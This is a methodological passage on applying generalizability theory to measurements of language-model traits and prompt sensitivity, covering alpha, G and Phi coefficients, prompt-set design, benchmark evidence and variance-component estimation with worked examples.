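Alpha is also a generalizability coefficient. Let σ²(*p*) be the variance between respondents and σ²(*pi*) the respondent × item interaction, including any residual noise. The item variances then add up to *k*(σ²(*p*) + σ²(*pi*)), and the variance of the totals is *k*²σ²(*p*) + *k*σ²(*pi*). Substituting both into the formula gives

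α = σ²(*p*) / (σ²(*p*) + σ²(*pi*)/*k*).

Cronbach's alpha is the generalizability coefficient (G) for a study in which items are the only facet and respondents are the objects of measurement. Here the respondents are prompts, so a high alpha means that a prompt that raises a model's score on one agreeableness item tends to raise its scores on the others too.

The table below gives some of the models' lowest and highest alphas across the five traits on the 300-item inventory. Instruction tuning is further training to follow instructions, and a base model has not had it.

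| Model | Type | Range of alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Base | −0.63 to 0.07 |
| PaLM 62B | Base | −0.55 to 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.29 to 0.53 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.97 |

The values are high partly because the test has 60 items per trait. With that many items, an alpha of 0.97 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.35.

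These alphas cannot support a claim that GPT-4o has a stable level of agreeableness. Adding a full point to every score would leave alpha unchanged, so alpha does not measure the level. It also requires scores to vary across prompts. If a model gave the same answers under every prompt, σ²(*p*) would be zero and alpha would be undefined, even though this would be the ideal result for someone who wants a score that doesn't depend on the prompt.

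In a small example of this from the study, one version of Flan-PaLM with 62 billion parameters answered two items identically under all 1,250 profiles, and the researchers had to remove those items to compute reliability. PaLM 62B is a larger example. It failed the reliability test, yet on the 44-item inventory the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its scores were identical for each trait, so at least half of the profiles gave the same score. Its low alphas therefore do not show that its average score varies much between prompts. This stability is not evidence that PaLM 62B has a personality, since a model that always picks the same option would also be stable.

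The illustrative components make the contrast clearer. If we study one model and treat prompt variants as respondents, the variance between respondents is σ²(*v*) + σ²(*mv*), or 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. Their interaction with items has a variance of 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15. With 60 items and no chance in the responses,

α = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.15/60) = 0.97.

Rewordings alone, without personas, would thus produce an alpha as high as GPT-4o's. The same rewordings lowered G for ranking models to 0.54 in the study with one variant. The 0.08 of variance from rewordings is signal when calculating alpha. When calculating G, the 0.06 from the model × variant interaction is error, and the other 0.02 cancels out.

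### Differences among personas

The example does not mean that the high alphas of Serapio-García and colleagues come from rewordings. They may come mostly from the biographies, and in that case they show that a model can play someone consistently across items. The difficulty is that alpha combines the two. With *b* for biography and *f* for format (one of the 25 combinations of instruction and postamble), the variance between profiles is

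σ²(*p*) = σ²(*b*) + σ²(*f*) + σ²(*bf*).

For a claim about personas, only the variance between biographies, σ²(*b*), is signal. As with models, the format effect σ²(*f*) is error only for claims about score levels, while the interaction σ²(*bf*) is error for claims about rankings too. The design crosses every biography with every format, so one could analyze these components from the data, but alpha alone does not provide that analysis.

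Serapio-García and colleagues describe the variation in instructions and postambles as a robustness check and conclude that scores on the main inventory were robust to it. High alphas do not show this, because a format that raised every item score on a scale by a point would also increase alpha. The researchers also acknowledge that repeating the same personas with different instructions did not produce the random individual variance that a conventional factor analysis needs. The 1,250 profiles are much more like 50 respondents tested 25 times each than 1,250 separate people.

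The same issue affects the evidence of validity. Scores for the same trait on the two inventories correlated at 0.90 on average for both Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but at about zero for the three base Llama 2 models. The high correlations show that prompts that raise extraversion on one inventory also raise it on the other. Since the postambles had parallel meanings on both inventories, a format effect could contribute to the correlation. Scores for different traits correlated much less, as they should, but their average correlations of 0.39 and 0.42 were still far from zero. The personas themselves or a general effect of the prompt could be responsible.

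A second experiment gives more direct evidence about personas. The researchers added adjectives to the biographies to set one trait at a time to one of nine levels. For example, a persona at the fourth level of extraversion was "a bit introverted" and "a bit silent". Combining the 45 resulting trait profiles with the 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts. The researchers used only one format because they considered its robustness established, so the results generalize across biographies but not formats.

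In eleven of the twelve models, the intended level and the measured score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. But a rank correlation measures only whether the order is right. If a model scored 3.1 at the lowest level and 3.9 at the highest, with the other levels in order between them, the correlation would be perfect, though every persona would be close to average. The researchers therefore also compared median scores at the two extremes, where the largest possible difference is 4 points. The difference was 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B but about 2 at most for the three smallest models. At least two of these three were among the eleven models with correlations of at least 0.80.

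Testing whether a model plays personas faithfully therefore requires two checks. The G or Phi coefficient, computed with personas in place of models, shows whether the study can distinguish personas across new formats and items. The distance between each persona's score and its target shows whether the model played the persona at the right strength. The second check is needed because a study could distinguish personas reliably even if the model made all of them a point too agreeable.

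Besides answering the questionnaire, the largest tested model of each family wrote social media posts in these personas, and a separate tool estimated personality from the text. Questionnaire scores and text estimates correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. This is good evidence that the models followed their descriptions across tasks. But each description named the trait and its level, so a model's disposition without a description cannot be inferred from the correlation.

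The same data also allow a comparison between models, which treats variation across the biographies as noise. On the 44-item inventory, the median agreeableness score rose from 3.33 to 3.67 to 3.89 as Flan-PaLM grew from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters. On the 300-item inventory, only extraversion and conscientiousness rose noticeably with size. The apparent effect of size on agreeableness therefore depends on the items. Alpha could not have shown this because it is computed within each model.

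### The level of one model

Many trait claims concern only one model, as in "GPT-3.5 is high on Machiavellianism". With a single model there is no variance between models, so G is undefined. Setting σ²(*m*) to zero would make G zero no matter how precise the measurement was. A researcher could take σ²(*m*) from a study of many models, but the resulting G would describe how well the test distinguishes between models in general, and would be the same for a model at the midpoint of the scale as for one at the top.

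What matters for such a claim is how far the model's score lies from a reference value, relative to the absolute error. Robert Brennan and Michael Kane faced a similar problem in *An index of dependability for mastery tests* (1977). A mastery test decides whether each person knows enough to pass. If everyone in a class knows the material well, their universe scores hardly differ and Phi is low, but nearly all the decisions to pass them are correct. Their index takes the distance from the cut score λ into account:

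Φ(λ) = [σ²(*m*) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(*m*) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)].

It equals Phi when the overall average μ is exactly at the cut score and rises as the average moves away in either direction. For one model, σ²(*m*) drops out and the model's own universe score μₘ replaces the overall average:

Φ(λ) = (μₘ − λ)² / [(μₘ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)].

The universe score is unknown, and simply inserting the observed average makes the index too high, because measurement error increases the squared distance by σ²(Δ) on average. Subtracting this amount from the squared distance gives the estimate

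Φ(λ) ≈ 1 − σ²(Δ) / (observed average − λ)²,

or zero if the result is negative.

The model in the illustrative study scored 3.8, with an error variance, σ²(Δ), of 0.1225. If the reference is the midpoint of 3, the distance is 0.8 and the index is 1 − 0.1225/0.64, or 0.81. If the reference is a human average of 3.5, the distance is 0.3 and the index is zero, because the squared distance is smaller than the error variance. The score therefore supports the claim that the model is above the midpoint, but not the claim that it is more agreeable than the average person.

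GPT-3.5's Machiavellianism score in the study by Li and colleagues was also 0.30 above the human average. The illustrative components are not enough to refute that claim, but the study used only one wording of the instructions, so it could not estimate the error that matters most, which is how much the score varies with the wording.

A researcher can estimate the absolute error by testing a single model under several variants. This gives σ²(*v*) and σ²(*mv*) only as a sum, but the formula needs only the sum because both have the same divisor. For example, Gupta and colleagues' openness scores for ChatGPT under three prompts were 4.48, 3.32 and 2.57, with an average of 3.46. The estimated error variance of this average is 0.31, counting only variation between prompts. This is larger than the squared distance from the midpoint, 0.21, so the index is zero. If the third prompt's scale was scored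 the wrong way round, its score should be 3.43, and the index rises to 0.75. Three prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that the original scores cannot support a claim about ChatGPT's level of openness.

The documentation of Lertap 5, a program for test analysis, describes the index as measuring agreement with a squared-error loss function, so it weights cases by their squared distance from the cut score and does not give the probability that the model is on the correct side. The index also depends on the reference value λ, so the researcher should choose λ before seeing the scores. If λ is a human average, the people behind it usually answered under one wording of the instructions, and another wording might have given a different average.

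### Changes after fine-tuning

A claim that fine-tuning made a model more agreeable compares two checkpoints, or saved versions, of that model. G is a poor choice here because two objects give almost no information about the variance between objects. Even with 42 systems, Anand found that the uncertainty interval for that variance was more than 100% of the estimate, compared with roughly ±7% for the minimum detectable difference.

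If both checkpoints receive the same prompts and items, the researcher can subtract the earlier score from the later one for each prompt variant and item, and estimate how much these differences vary between variants and between items. This is better than using the 0.81 points calculated for two unrelated models. Two checkpoints probably react to rewordings in similar ways, in which case a smaller change would be detectable. But fine-tuning can also change how a model reacts to a format, and then a change that appears under one prompt may disappear under another.

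The appropriate calculation for each type of claim is as follows:

| Claim | Object of measurement | Error term | Coefficient or criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some models are more agreeable than others | Models | Relative error, σ²(δ) | G; for one pair, the minimum detectable difference |
| This model is highly agreeable | One model | Absolute error, σ²(Δ) | Φ(λ) for one model, with a stated reference value |
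| Fine-tuning made this model more agreeable | Two checkpoints of one model | Variation of the change across variants, items and replicates | The change divided by its standard error |
| This model plays its personas faithfully | Personas that one model plays | Relative error for their order, absolute error for their levels | G or Phi across personas, and the distance from each target |

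## Assembling the set of prompts

A prompt set is a sample from a larger universe of prompts, and the researcher should describe that universe before writing any prompts. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) covers formats that a user might plausibly write without trying to make the model fail. For a personality test, the universe could be all the clear ways in which a psychologist might present a statement and ask for a rating from 1 to 5. This universe excludes prompts full of typing errors, but a researcher studying how a model behaves with ordinary users would include them.

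Seven parts of a prompt can vary. One is the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. The examples below use the item "You love to help others."

| Part | Two possible versions | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Item paraphrase | "You love to help others"; "You greatly enjoy helping people" | A weaker verb, such as "like", makes the statement easier to agree with |
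| Task instruction | Rate how accurate the statement is; rate how far you agree | People may not treat the two questions as equivalent |
| Option symbols | A to E; 1 to 5 | The scoring must follow the symbols |
| Option order | "Very accurate" first; "Very inaccurate" first | Only these two orders keep the scale in sequence |
| Item order | The order in the manual; a random order | It matters only if the model sees several items in one conversation |
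| System prompt | None; "You are a helpful assistant." | "Helpful" is close to what an agreeableness test measures |
| Preceding conversation | None; a few messages about a recipe | A hostile or friendly exchange changes more than the form |

Some of these choices have few reasonable versions, and others have too many to test. Li and colleagues used all 120 orders of five answer options, but only two of them keep the scale in sequence, and questionnaires for people rarely use the other 118. Ten items can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, so the researcher has to draw a few at random.

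Deciding whether a variant keeps the original meaning is harder. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) could use a simple criterion because it tested models on exam-like benchmarks. A change preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. An LLM judge checked samples of every type of change, and three experts checked the riskiest types. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

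Trait items have no correct answer, so this criterion doesn't apply to them. Romanou and colleagues count adding a persona as a harmless change. That is reasonable for a mathematics question, but in a trait test a persona changes who is answering. A better criterion for trait items is whether people would answer both versions with the same rating. Raters can judge this directly, or the researcher can give each version to a separate group of people and compare the average answers.

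### Writing the variants

The most controlled method is to write rules by hand and let a program combine them. Sclar and colleagues built a grammar in which a format consists of fields, each a label such as "Passage:" or "Answer:" followed by text. The program can change the punctuation after each label, the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the way options are numbered, but not the words of the labels. This defines the set of possible formats precisely, so anyone can draw a random sample from it. However, the set is narrow because it contains no rewordings.

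Prompts from published studies, such as the three that Gupta and colleagues compared, have the advantage that researchers actually use them. But a test's original prompt may not be typical of its paraphrases. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found that four OpenAI models did better with a benchmark's own instructions than with the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. For the oldest of the four, the difference averaged 21 percentage points.

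For large sets, generating variants with a language model takes the least work. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write about 5,000 instructions in three ways: rephrasing an existing instruction, describing the task and then writing new instructions for it, and doing those two steps separately with examples of the task. A member of the team read every paraphrase and accepted 90% of those for one benchmark and 84% for another. Leaving the faulty ones in barely changed how the models ranked, so the team concluded that manual checking is unnecessary.

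Paraphrases of trait items are still worth checking, because one that turns "love to help" into "like to help" may raise every model's score, which a comparison of rankings would not reveal. The paraphrases can also be too similar. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by GPT-4o did little harm to most models, and suggest that a model may standardize the language, making questions easier. A set written entirely by one model could therefore lead the researcher to underestimate prompt variance. Mixing hand-written, published and generated variants reduces this risk, and recording each variant's origin lets the researcher check whether the sources differ.

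### Which combinations to test

If each of the seven parts has two versions, crossing them all gives 2⁷ = 128 prompt variants. With 10 items, each model must answer 1,280 prompts, even without replicates. Full crossing is practical when there are only a few prompts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) crossed 16 models with several prompting strategies and seven rating tasks on school lesson transcripts, and analysed the errors with generalizability theory. The choice of model and strategy reliably accounted for only 15% of the error.

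A fractional design tests a planned subset of the combinations. Suppose we code the two versions of each part as +1 and −1. We let the first four parts take all 16 combinations of codes, then set the code of each of the other three parts to the product of three of the first four codes, using a different three each time. These 16 variants let us estimate the average effect of each part separately from the interactions between pairs of parts. However, some of these pairwise interactions cannot be told apart from each other, and the estimates are correct only if interactions among three or more parts are negligible.

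Prompts may not satisfy that assumption. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three formats, each differing from the previous one by a single small change. Accuracy moved steadily in one direction in about a third of the chains, the rate expected by chance. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to prompts for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single change did, and the order of the two changes mattered.

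Sampling combinations at random avoids the assumption. The researcher draws a version of each part independently, repeats this until there are enough variants, and uses the same variants for every model. The average over this sample estimates the average over all 128 combinations, however the parts interact. The researcher learns less about which part caused a difference, but a claim about a trait usually doesn't require knowing that.

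Each variant needs to be tested on only some of the items. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a balanced way to sample pairs of variants and items. At each step, the algorithm picks one of the variants with the fewest tests so far, then pairs it with one of the least-tested items it has not yet been paired with. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated average performance more simply, by drawing a random paraphrase for each question and repeating the whole test 20 times.

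The illustrative variance components make it possible to compare these designs at the same cost of 80 responses per model, spread over 10 items:

| Design | Variants | Items per variant | Replicates | Relative error variance | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single variant | 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.0845 | 0.54 |
| Full crossing of variants and items | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.0215 | 0.82 |
| Balanced sampling of pairs | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.0170 | 0.85 |
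| A new variant for every response | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0.0148 | 0.87 |

Most of the gain comes from replacing replicates with variants. Beyond eight variants the improvement is small, because the model × item interaction contributes 0.0100 in every row. The last design also has a serious drawback, since each model is given each variant only once and the analysis cannot separate the model × variant interaction from the other noise. Using 20 variants with 4 items each makes that separation possible. All these figures assume that every model answers the same pairs.

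Polo and colleagues wanted the whole distribution of scores across 100 prompt templates, at a fraction of the cost of testing them all. Their method, PromptEval, predicts the answers that the researcher did not collect. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer to question *j* under template *i* is

P(*Y*ᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ measures how well the template works and βⱼ how hard the question is. The program fits these values to the collected answers and fills in the rest. More advanced versions also use features of the template's text, so that similar templates inform one another's estimates. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the method estimated the distribution accurately at the cost of running the exam with two templates.

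The formula has no term for the interaction between template and question. In the illustrative components, this interaction is larger than the variants' average effects (0.15 versus 0.08 within a single model). PromptEval is therefore better suited to estimating average scores under each template than to predicting particular answers. The method also requires a set of templates chosen in advance, and the paper lists how to choose prompts as an open question.

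### Prompt effects on benchmarks, 2023 to 2026

Sclar and colleagues tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best format and the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so using the same format for all models did not make the comparison fair.

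The spread tends to grow with the number of formats tested. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. A variance does not tend to grow this way, so it is easier to compare between studies. Sclar and colleagues also developed a search that finds the best and worst formats with few tests. The search is useful for finding the limits of a model's performance, but it concentrates on extremes, so its results are not a representative sample for estimating a variance.

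Mizrahi and colleagues studied the effect of prompt wording across 20 models and 39 tasks. In one example of a model × variant interaction, changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered the accuracy of one version of Flan-T5, an open Google model, by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger version by 46. They proposed that benchmarks report results over many paraphrases, using the average for model developers and the maximum for companies that can pick the best prompt for their product. Only the average makes sense for traits, because they have no correct answers and the "best" prompt for agreeableness would just be the one that produces the highest score.

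Averaging over varied content can hide much of the effect of the prompt template. When Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, most models had an average spread of around 10 points within a subject, but their overall scores varied relatively little. One model came first under every template. A trait scale probably resembles a single subject more than the whole exam, because its items are few and similar.

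These models are old, but Romanou and colleagues tested the robustness of newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models in 2025. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
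|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the worst of several changes, so it exaggerates the typical effect. Still, the newer models clearly react to prompts, though most hardly react to paraphrases. A single change also altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

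Romanou and colleagues then split the variance of right and wrong answers within each model, using the same decomposition as in the first section. Variance across versions of the prompt for the same question made up about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so this share includes chance variation between responses and is an upper limit on the effect of prompts.

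The share of one half describes single answers, and it is less of a problem when a trait is measured over many items. The illustrative components give almost the same share. For one model at temperature 0, the variance between items is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, and the variance within items is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.23, or 48% of the total. Only 0.08 of the 0.23 comes from variants that move the model's average. The other 0.15 comes from changes on particular items, which mostly cancel out over a long test.

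### Scoring errors and vague prompts

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, doubt that models are as sensitive as these results suggest and attribute much of the effect to scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Where possible, they scored the answers both by fixed rules and with an LLM judge that compared each reply with the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the fixed rule was to take the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

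The difference was large for Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% under the rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the rules could recognize equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable rankings, so the problem is limited to crude rules.

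This is strong evidence that bad scoring can create prompt variance, but some variance remained after the scoring changed. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation between the four models' rankings rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human raters also checked 600 of Gemma 2's GPQA answers, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. Only 52% of the questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. The average can therefore stay stable while many individual answers change, so the findings of Hua and of Romanou can both hold.

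An LLM judge can identify which option a reply chose, even though trait items have no right or wrong answers. The objection applies particularly to studies that rank option probabilities, as Serapio-García and colleagues did. Researchers can test the objection by also collecting written replies and estimating the variance components separately for each method. If σ²(*mv*) is large for the probabilities and close to zero for the replies, most of that variance came from the scoring.

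Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute prompt sensitivity to the minimal prompts many studies use, which neither explain the task nor list the allowed answers. With such prompts, a model may assign each allowed answer a probability as low as 0.001 or 0.00001, so the comparison between answers depends on tiny differences. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten that state the task and the allowed answers, on three classification tasks and six Llama models.

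For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, average accuracy was 43.6% with minimal prompts and 57.0% with full instructions, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 14.4 points to 0.6. But on news classification, full instructions often lowered accuracy and increased the variation between prompts. The most reliable remedy was to include two worked examples per answer category in the prompt. Personality researchers can't easily do this, because sample ratings could influence the model's ratings.

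Gupta and colleagues found large differences between three personality prompts. Vague wording is unlikely to explain them, since all three prompts asked for a rating and specified the possible answers. Scoring is a more serious concern, because one of the prompts apparently had its scale reversed.

### Reporting contested variants separately

Prompt variance is a property of a model and a prompt set together, and the choice of set can change it enormously. Suppose a researcher pools the 20 MMLU prompts of Pecher and colleagues. By the decomposition in the first section, the variance for Llama 3.1 is the average variance within the two groups plus the variance between their means:

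(14.4² + 0.6²)/2 + (13.4/2)² ≈ 104 + 45 = 149.

This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 0.6 if the researcher includes only full instructions. Similarly, a study of Claude Opus 4.5 that used only paraphrases would probably find it very stable, while one that included typing errors would not.

Including contested prompts and excluding them are both defensible, but they support different claims, so researchers should report the prompt variance for both a core set and a full set. The core set contains variants that nearly everyone would accept as equivalent and reasonable, such as careful paraphrases and the two natural option orders. The full set adds contested variants, such as jumbled options, typing errors, minimal prompts, or a system prompt that calls the model helpful. Researchers should assign every variant to a set before seeing any scores, because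 removing variants that produce odd results would artificially lower the variance. Publishing all the prompts allows critics to divide them differently.

The dispute matters most for studies with few prompts. Suppose the illustrative σ²(*mv*) of 0.06 comes from the full set, while the core set gives 0.02 and all other components stay the same. With one variant, 10 items and 8 replicates, G would be 0.54 for the full set and 0.69 for the core set, a difference that could determine whether a ranking is credible. With eight variants and one replicate, G would be 0.82 and 0.86, respectively.

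## Estimating the variance components from model responses

G and Phi coefficients depend on variance components that researchers must estimate from a limited table of responses. The classic method is analysis of variance. As a small example, suppose three models each take a ten-item agreeableness test twice under each of three prompt variants. Each number below is a model's average over the ten items in one run, so the two numbers in a cell are replicates.

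| Model | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1, 4.3 | 3.6, 3.6 | 3.8, 4.0 | 3.9 |
| B | 3.4, 3.6 | 3.5, 3.7 | 3.4, 3.4 | 3.5 |
| C | 3.4, 3.4 | 3.1, 3.5 | 2.5, 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The scores are invented to fit the illustrative components. When scores are averaged over a fixed set of ten items, those components are 0.11 for models, 0.023 for variants, 0.072 for the model × variant interaction (0.06 + 0.12/10) and 0.02 for replicates. Estimates from the table can be checked against these values.

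### The analysis-of-variance method

The variance of the three models' averages overestimates the signal, because the averages also contain noise from prompts and replicates. Here that variance is 0.16, using a divisor of 2, one less than the number of models. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that such an estimate is too high by the average squared standard error of the averages. Analysis of variance estimates this excess and subtracts it.

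To get the mean square for each source of variation, we add up its squared deviations over all 18 scores and divide by the degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that can vary independently. The three models' means deviate from the overall mean of 3.5 by 0.4, 0 and −0.4. These deviations must add up to zero, so only two are independent. For model A under variant 1, the interaction deviation is 4.2 − 3.9 − 3.7 + 3.5 = 0.1.

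| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.92 | 2 | 0.96 | σ²(*r*) + 2σ²(*mv*) + 6σ²(*m*) |
| Variant | 0.48 | 2 | 0.24 | σ²(*r*) + 2σ²(*mv*) + 6σ²(*v*) |
| Model × variant | 0.68 | 4 | 0.17 | σ²(*r*) + 2σ²(*mv*) |
| Replicate | 0.18 | 9 | 0.02 | σ²(*r*) |

The last column gives the value that each mean square would have on average over many such studies. The multipliers count scores: each cell contains 2, and each model and each variant has 6. Setting the observed mean squares equal to the expected ones gives four equations, which we solve from the bottom up:

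σ²(*r*) = 0.02
σ²(*mv*) = (0.17 − 0.02)/2 = 0.075
σ²(*v*) = (0.24 − 0.17)/6 = 0.012
σ²(*m*) = (0.96 − 0.17)/6 = 0.132

The method scales to much larger designs. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies it to a design that crosses five factors (persons, models, templates, formats and views), which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 effects, counting all interactions.

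If we had kept only the first score in each cell, the table would lose its bottom row. The interaction mean square would be 0.078, and it would estimate the sum of σ²(*mv*) and σ²(*r*). The depression study has one observation per cell, so its five-way interaction also includes the noise. The same is true of the four-way interaction in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring with 14,400 scores.

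This is harmless if future designs also collect one response per cell, because the two components then have the same divisor. It matters when a researcher wants to know whether replicates would help. With eight replicates under one variant, the error stays at 0.078 if the 0.078 is all interaction, but falls to 0.010 if it is all noise. Repeating a random tenth of the cells would often be enough to distinguish these cases, though it would make the data unbalanced.

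### Three or four variants are too few

The estimates from the table are close to the true values, but partly by luck. The variant component is estimated at 0.012, with an approximate 95% interval from 0 to about 1.5. The largest possible variance on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4, so the study provides almost no information about how much prompts shift all models together.

The general rule is simplest for a single model. Suppose its average score varies between prompt variants with an estimated variance of 0.08, as in the illustrative components, and that replicate noise is negligible. If the effects of variants are normally distributed, the 95% intervals are:

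| Number of variants | 95% interval for the variance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.022 to 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.026 to 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.038 to 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.046 to 0.17 |

More items or replicates would not narrow these intervals, because the number of variants limits the information.

The model × variant interaction is easier to estimate, since its degrees of freedom are the product of those for models and variants. In the small table its interval is 0.014 to 0.69. With ten models and four variants it would have 27 degrees of freedom, and the interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.9 times the estimate. This helps anyone who mainly cares about rankings. The calculation assumes that models react to prompts independently, but models from the same developer probably react alike, so the real interval is wider.

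Studies of AI agents have the same difficulty with scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and turns its outputs into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. On one web-browsing benchmark with only two scaffolds, the estimated agreement was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, so the scaffolds could agree hardly at all or moderately well.

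### Estimates below zero

The estimate of a variance component can be negative, even though a true variance can't be. If the variant mean square in the small table had been 0.10 instead of 0.24, the estimate of σ²(*v*) would have been (0.10 − 0.17)/6, or −0.012. Negative estimates are common in small studies. With the illustrative components and normally distributed effects, a study with three models, three variants and two replicates would give a negative estimate of the variant component about 38% of the time, although the true component is positive.

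Researchers usually replace negative variance estimates with zero. The depression study keeps them while solving for the other components and sets them to zero only for reporting, so that correcting one component doesn't distort the others. Both methods raise negative estimates to zero without lowering overestimates, so the reported components are too high on average. For this reason, it is better to publish the original estimates too.

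*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) illustrates what a zero or negative variance estimate means. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, using five prompt formats and five replicates. When the outcomes were analysed separately, four had a negative estimate for the model component. Hung rightly interprets this as a failure of the design to separate models from noise. The final analysis included only five models, so it could easily have missed real differences between them.

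Other zeros in the same study come from how Hung prepared the data. The five formats produce scores in different units, so Hung standardized the scores separately for each combination of model and format. Every combination then had an average of zero, which removed the model, format and model × format components before the analysis began. This standardization is acceptable for studying which outcomes a model prefers. In a trait study, it would remove the signal, because a model that agrees strongly with every agreeableness item would get the same average as one that disagrees with every item.

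Hung also simulated studies of the same size in which the prompt format had no effect. The share of the model-specific variance that the analysis attributed to format should have been zero, but it averaged 0.278, with a 95th percentile of 0.365. The share in the real data was 0.876. This comparison takes little effort and is worth making whenever a study's main result is a ratio of components.

### Restricted maximum likelihood

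The equations above require the same number of scores in every cell, but models often refuse to answer or break the required format. In Hung's study, 158 of 3,000 cells had no usable score, and restoring the balance meant dropping three models, including Claude.

Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, works with unbalanced data. It assumes that all effects are normally distributed and finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood does this too, but it treats the estimated overall average as known exactly, which makes its variance estimates too small. REML corrects for this, just as dividing by *n* − 1 corrects a sample variance. When the data are balanced and analysis of variance gives no negative estimates, the two methods give the same answers.

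The usual software is lme4, a package for the statistical language R. With one row of data per response, the full model from the second section is

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | variant) + (1 | item)
     + (1 | model:variant) + (1 | model:item) + (1 | variant:item)
     + (1 | model:variant:item), data = responses)
```

The 1 after the tilde represents the overall average, and each term in brackets adds a random deviation for every model, variant, item or combination. The residual is the replicate component. With one response per cell, the researcher has to delete the last bracketed term, since it would have as many levels as responses. If lme4 warns of a "singular" fit, it has usually estimated at least one component as zero, where analysis of variance might have given a negative estimate.

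REML can use incomplete data, but it doesn't correct for answers that are missing selectively. Claude refused 18.4% of Hung's scored questions, while GPT refused none. Applying REML to the available answers assumes that Claude's missing answers would have resembled those it gave under similar conditions.

A more common mistake is to leave out interactions. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits effects for brand, language, provider and prompt, but no interactions between them. It warns that the residual therefore "should not be described as pure repeat noise". *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fits participants and questions as random effects in lme4, also with no interactions in its basic model. It treats the language model as a fixed effect, so it estimates a separate average for each language model but does not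 estimate σ²(*m*).

If we leave the model × variant interaction out of the analysis of the small table, the residual absorbs it and becomes (0.68 + 0.18)/13 = 0.066, while the model component rises to 0.149. For a study with one variant and 100 replicates, these values predict a G of 0.996, because the calculation treats the whole residual as averaging out over responses. With the interaction included, the predicted G is 0.64. A researcher relying on the higher value would see no need for new prompts.

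Stanford AIMS Lab recommends including a term if it changes the conclusion, for example by lowering reliability from 0.9 to 0.6. By that standard, a study of prompt effects needs the model × variant interaction even when its statistical significance is doubtful.

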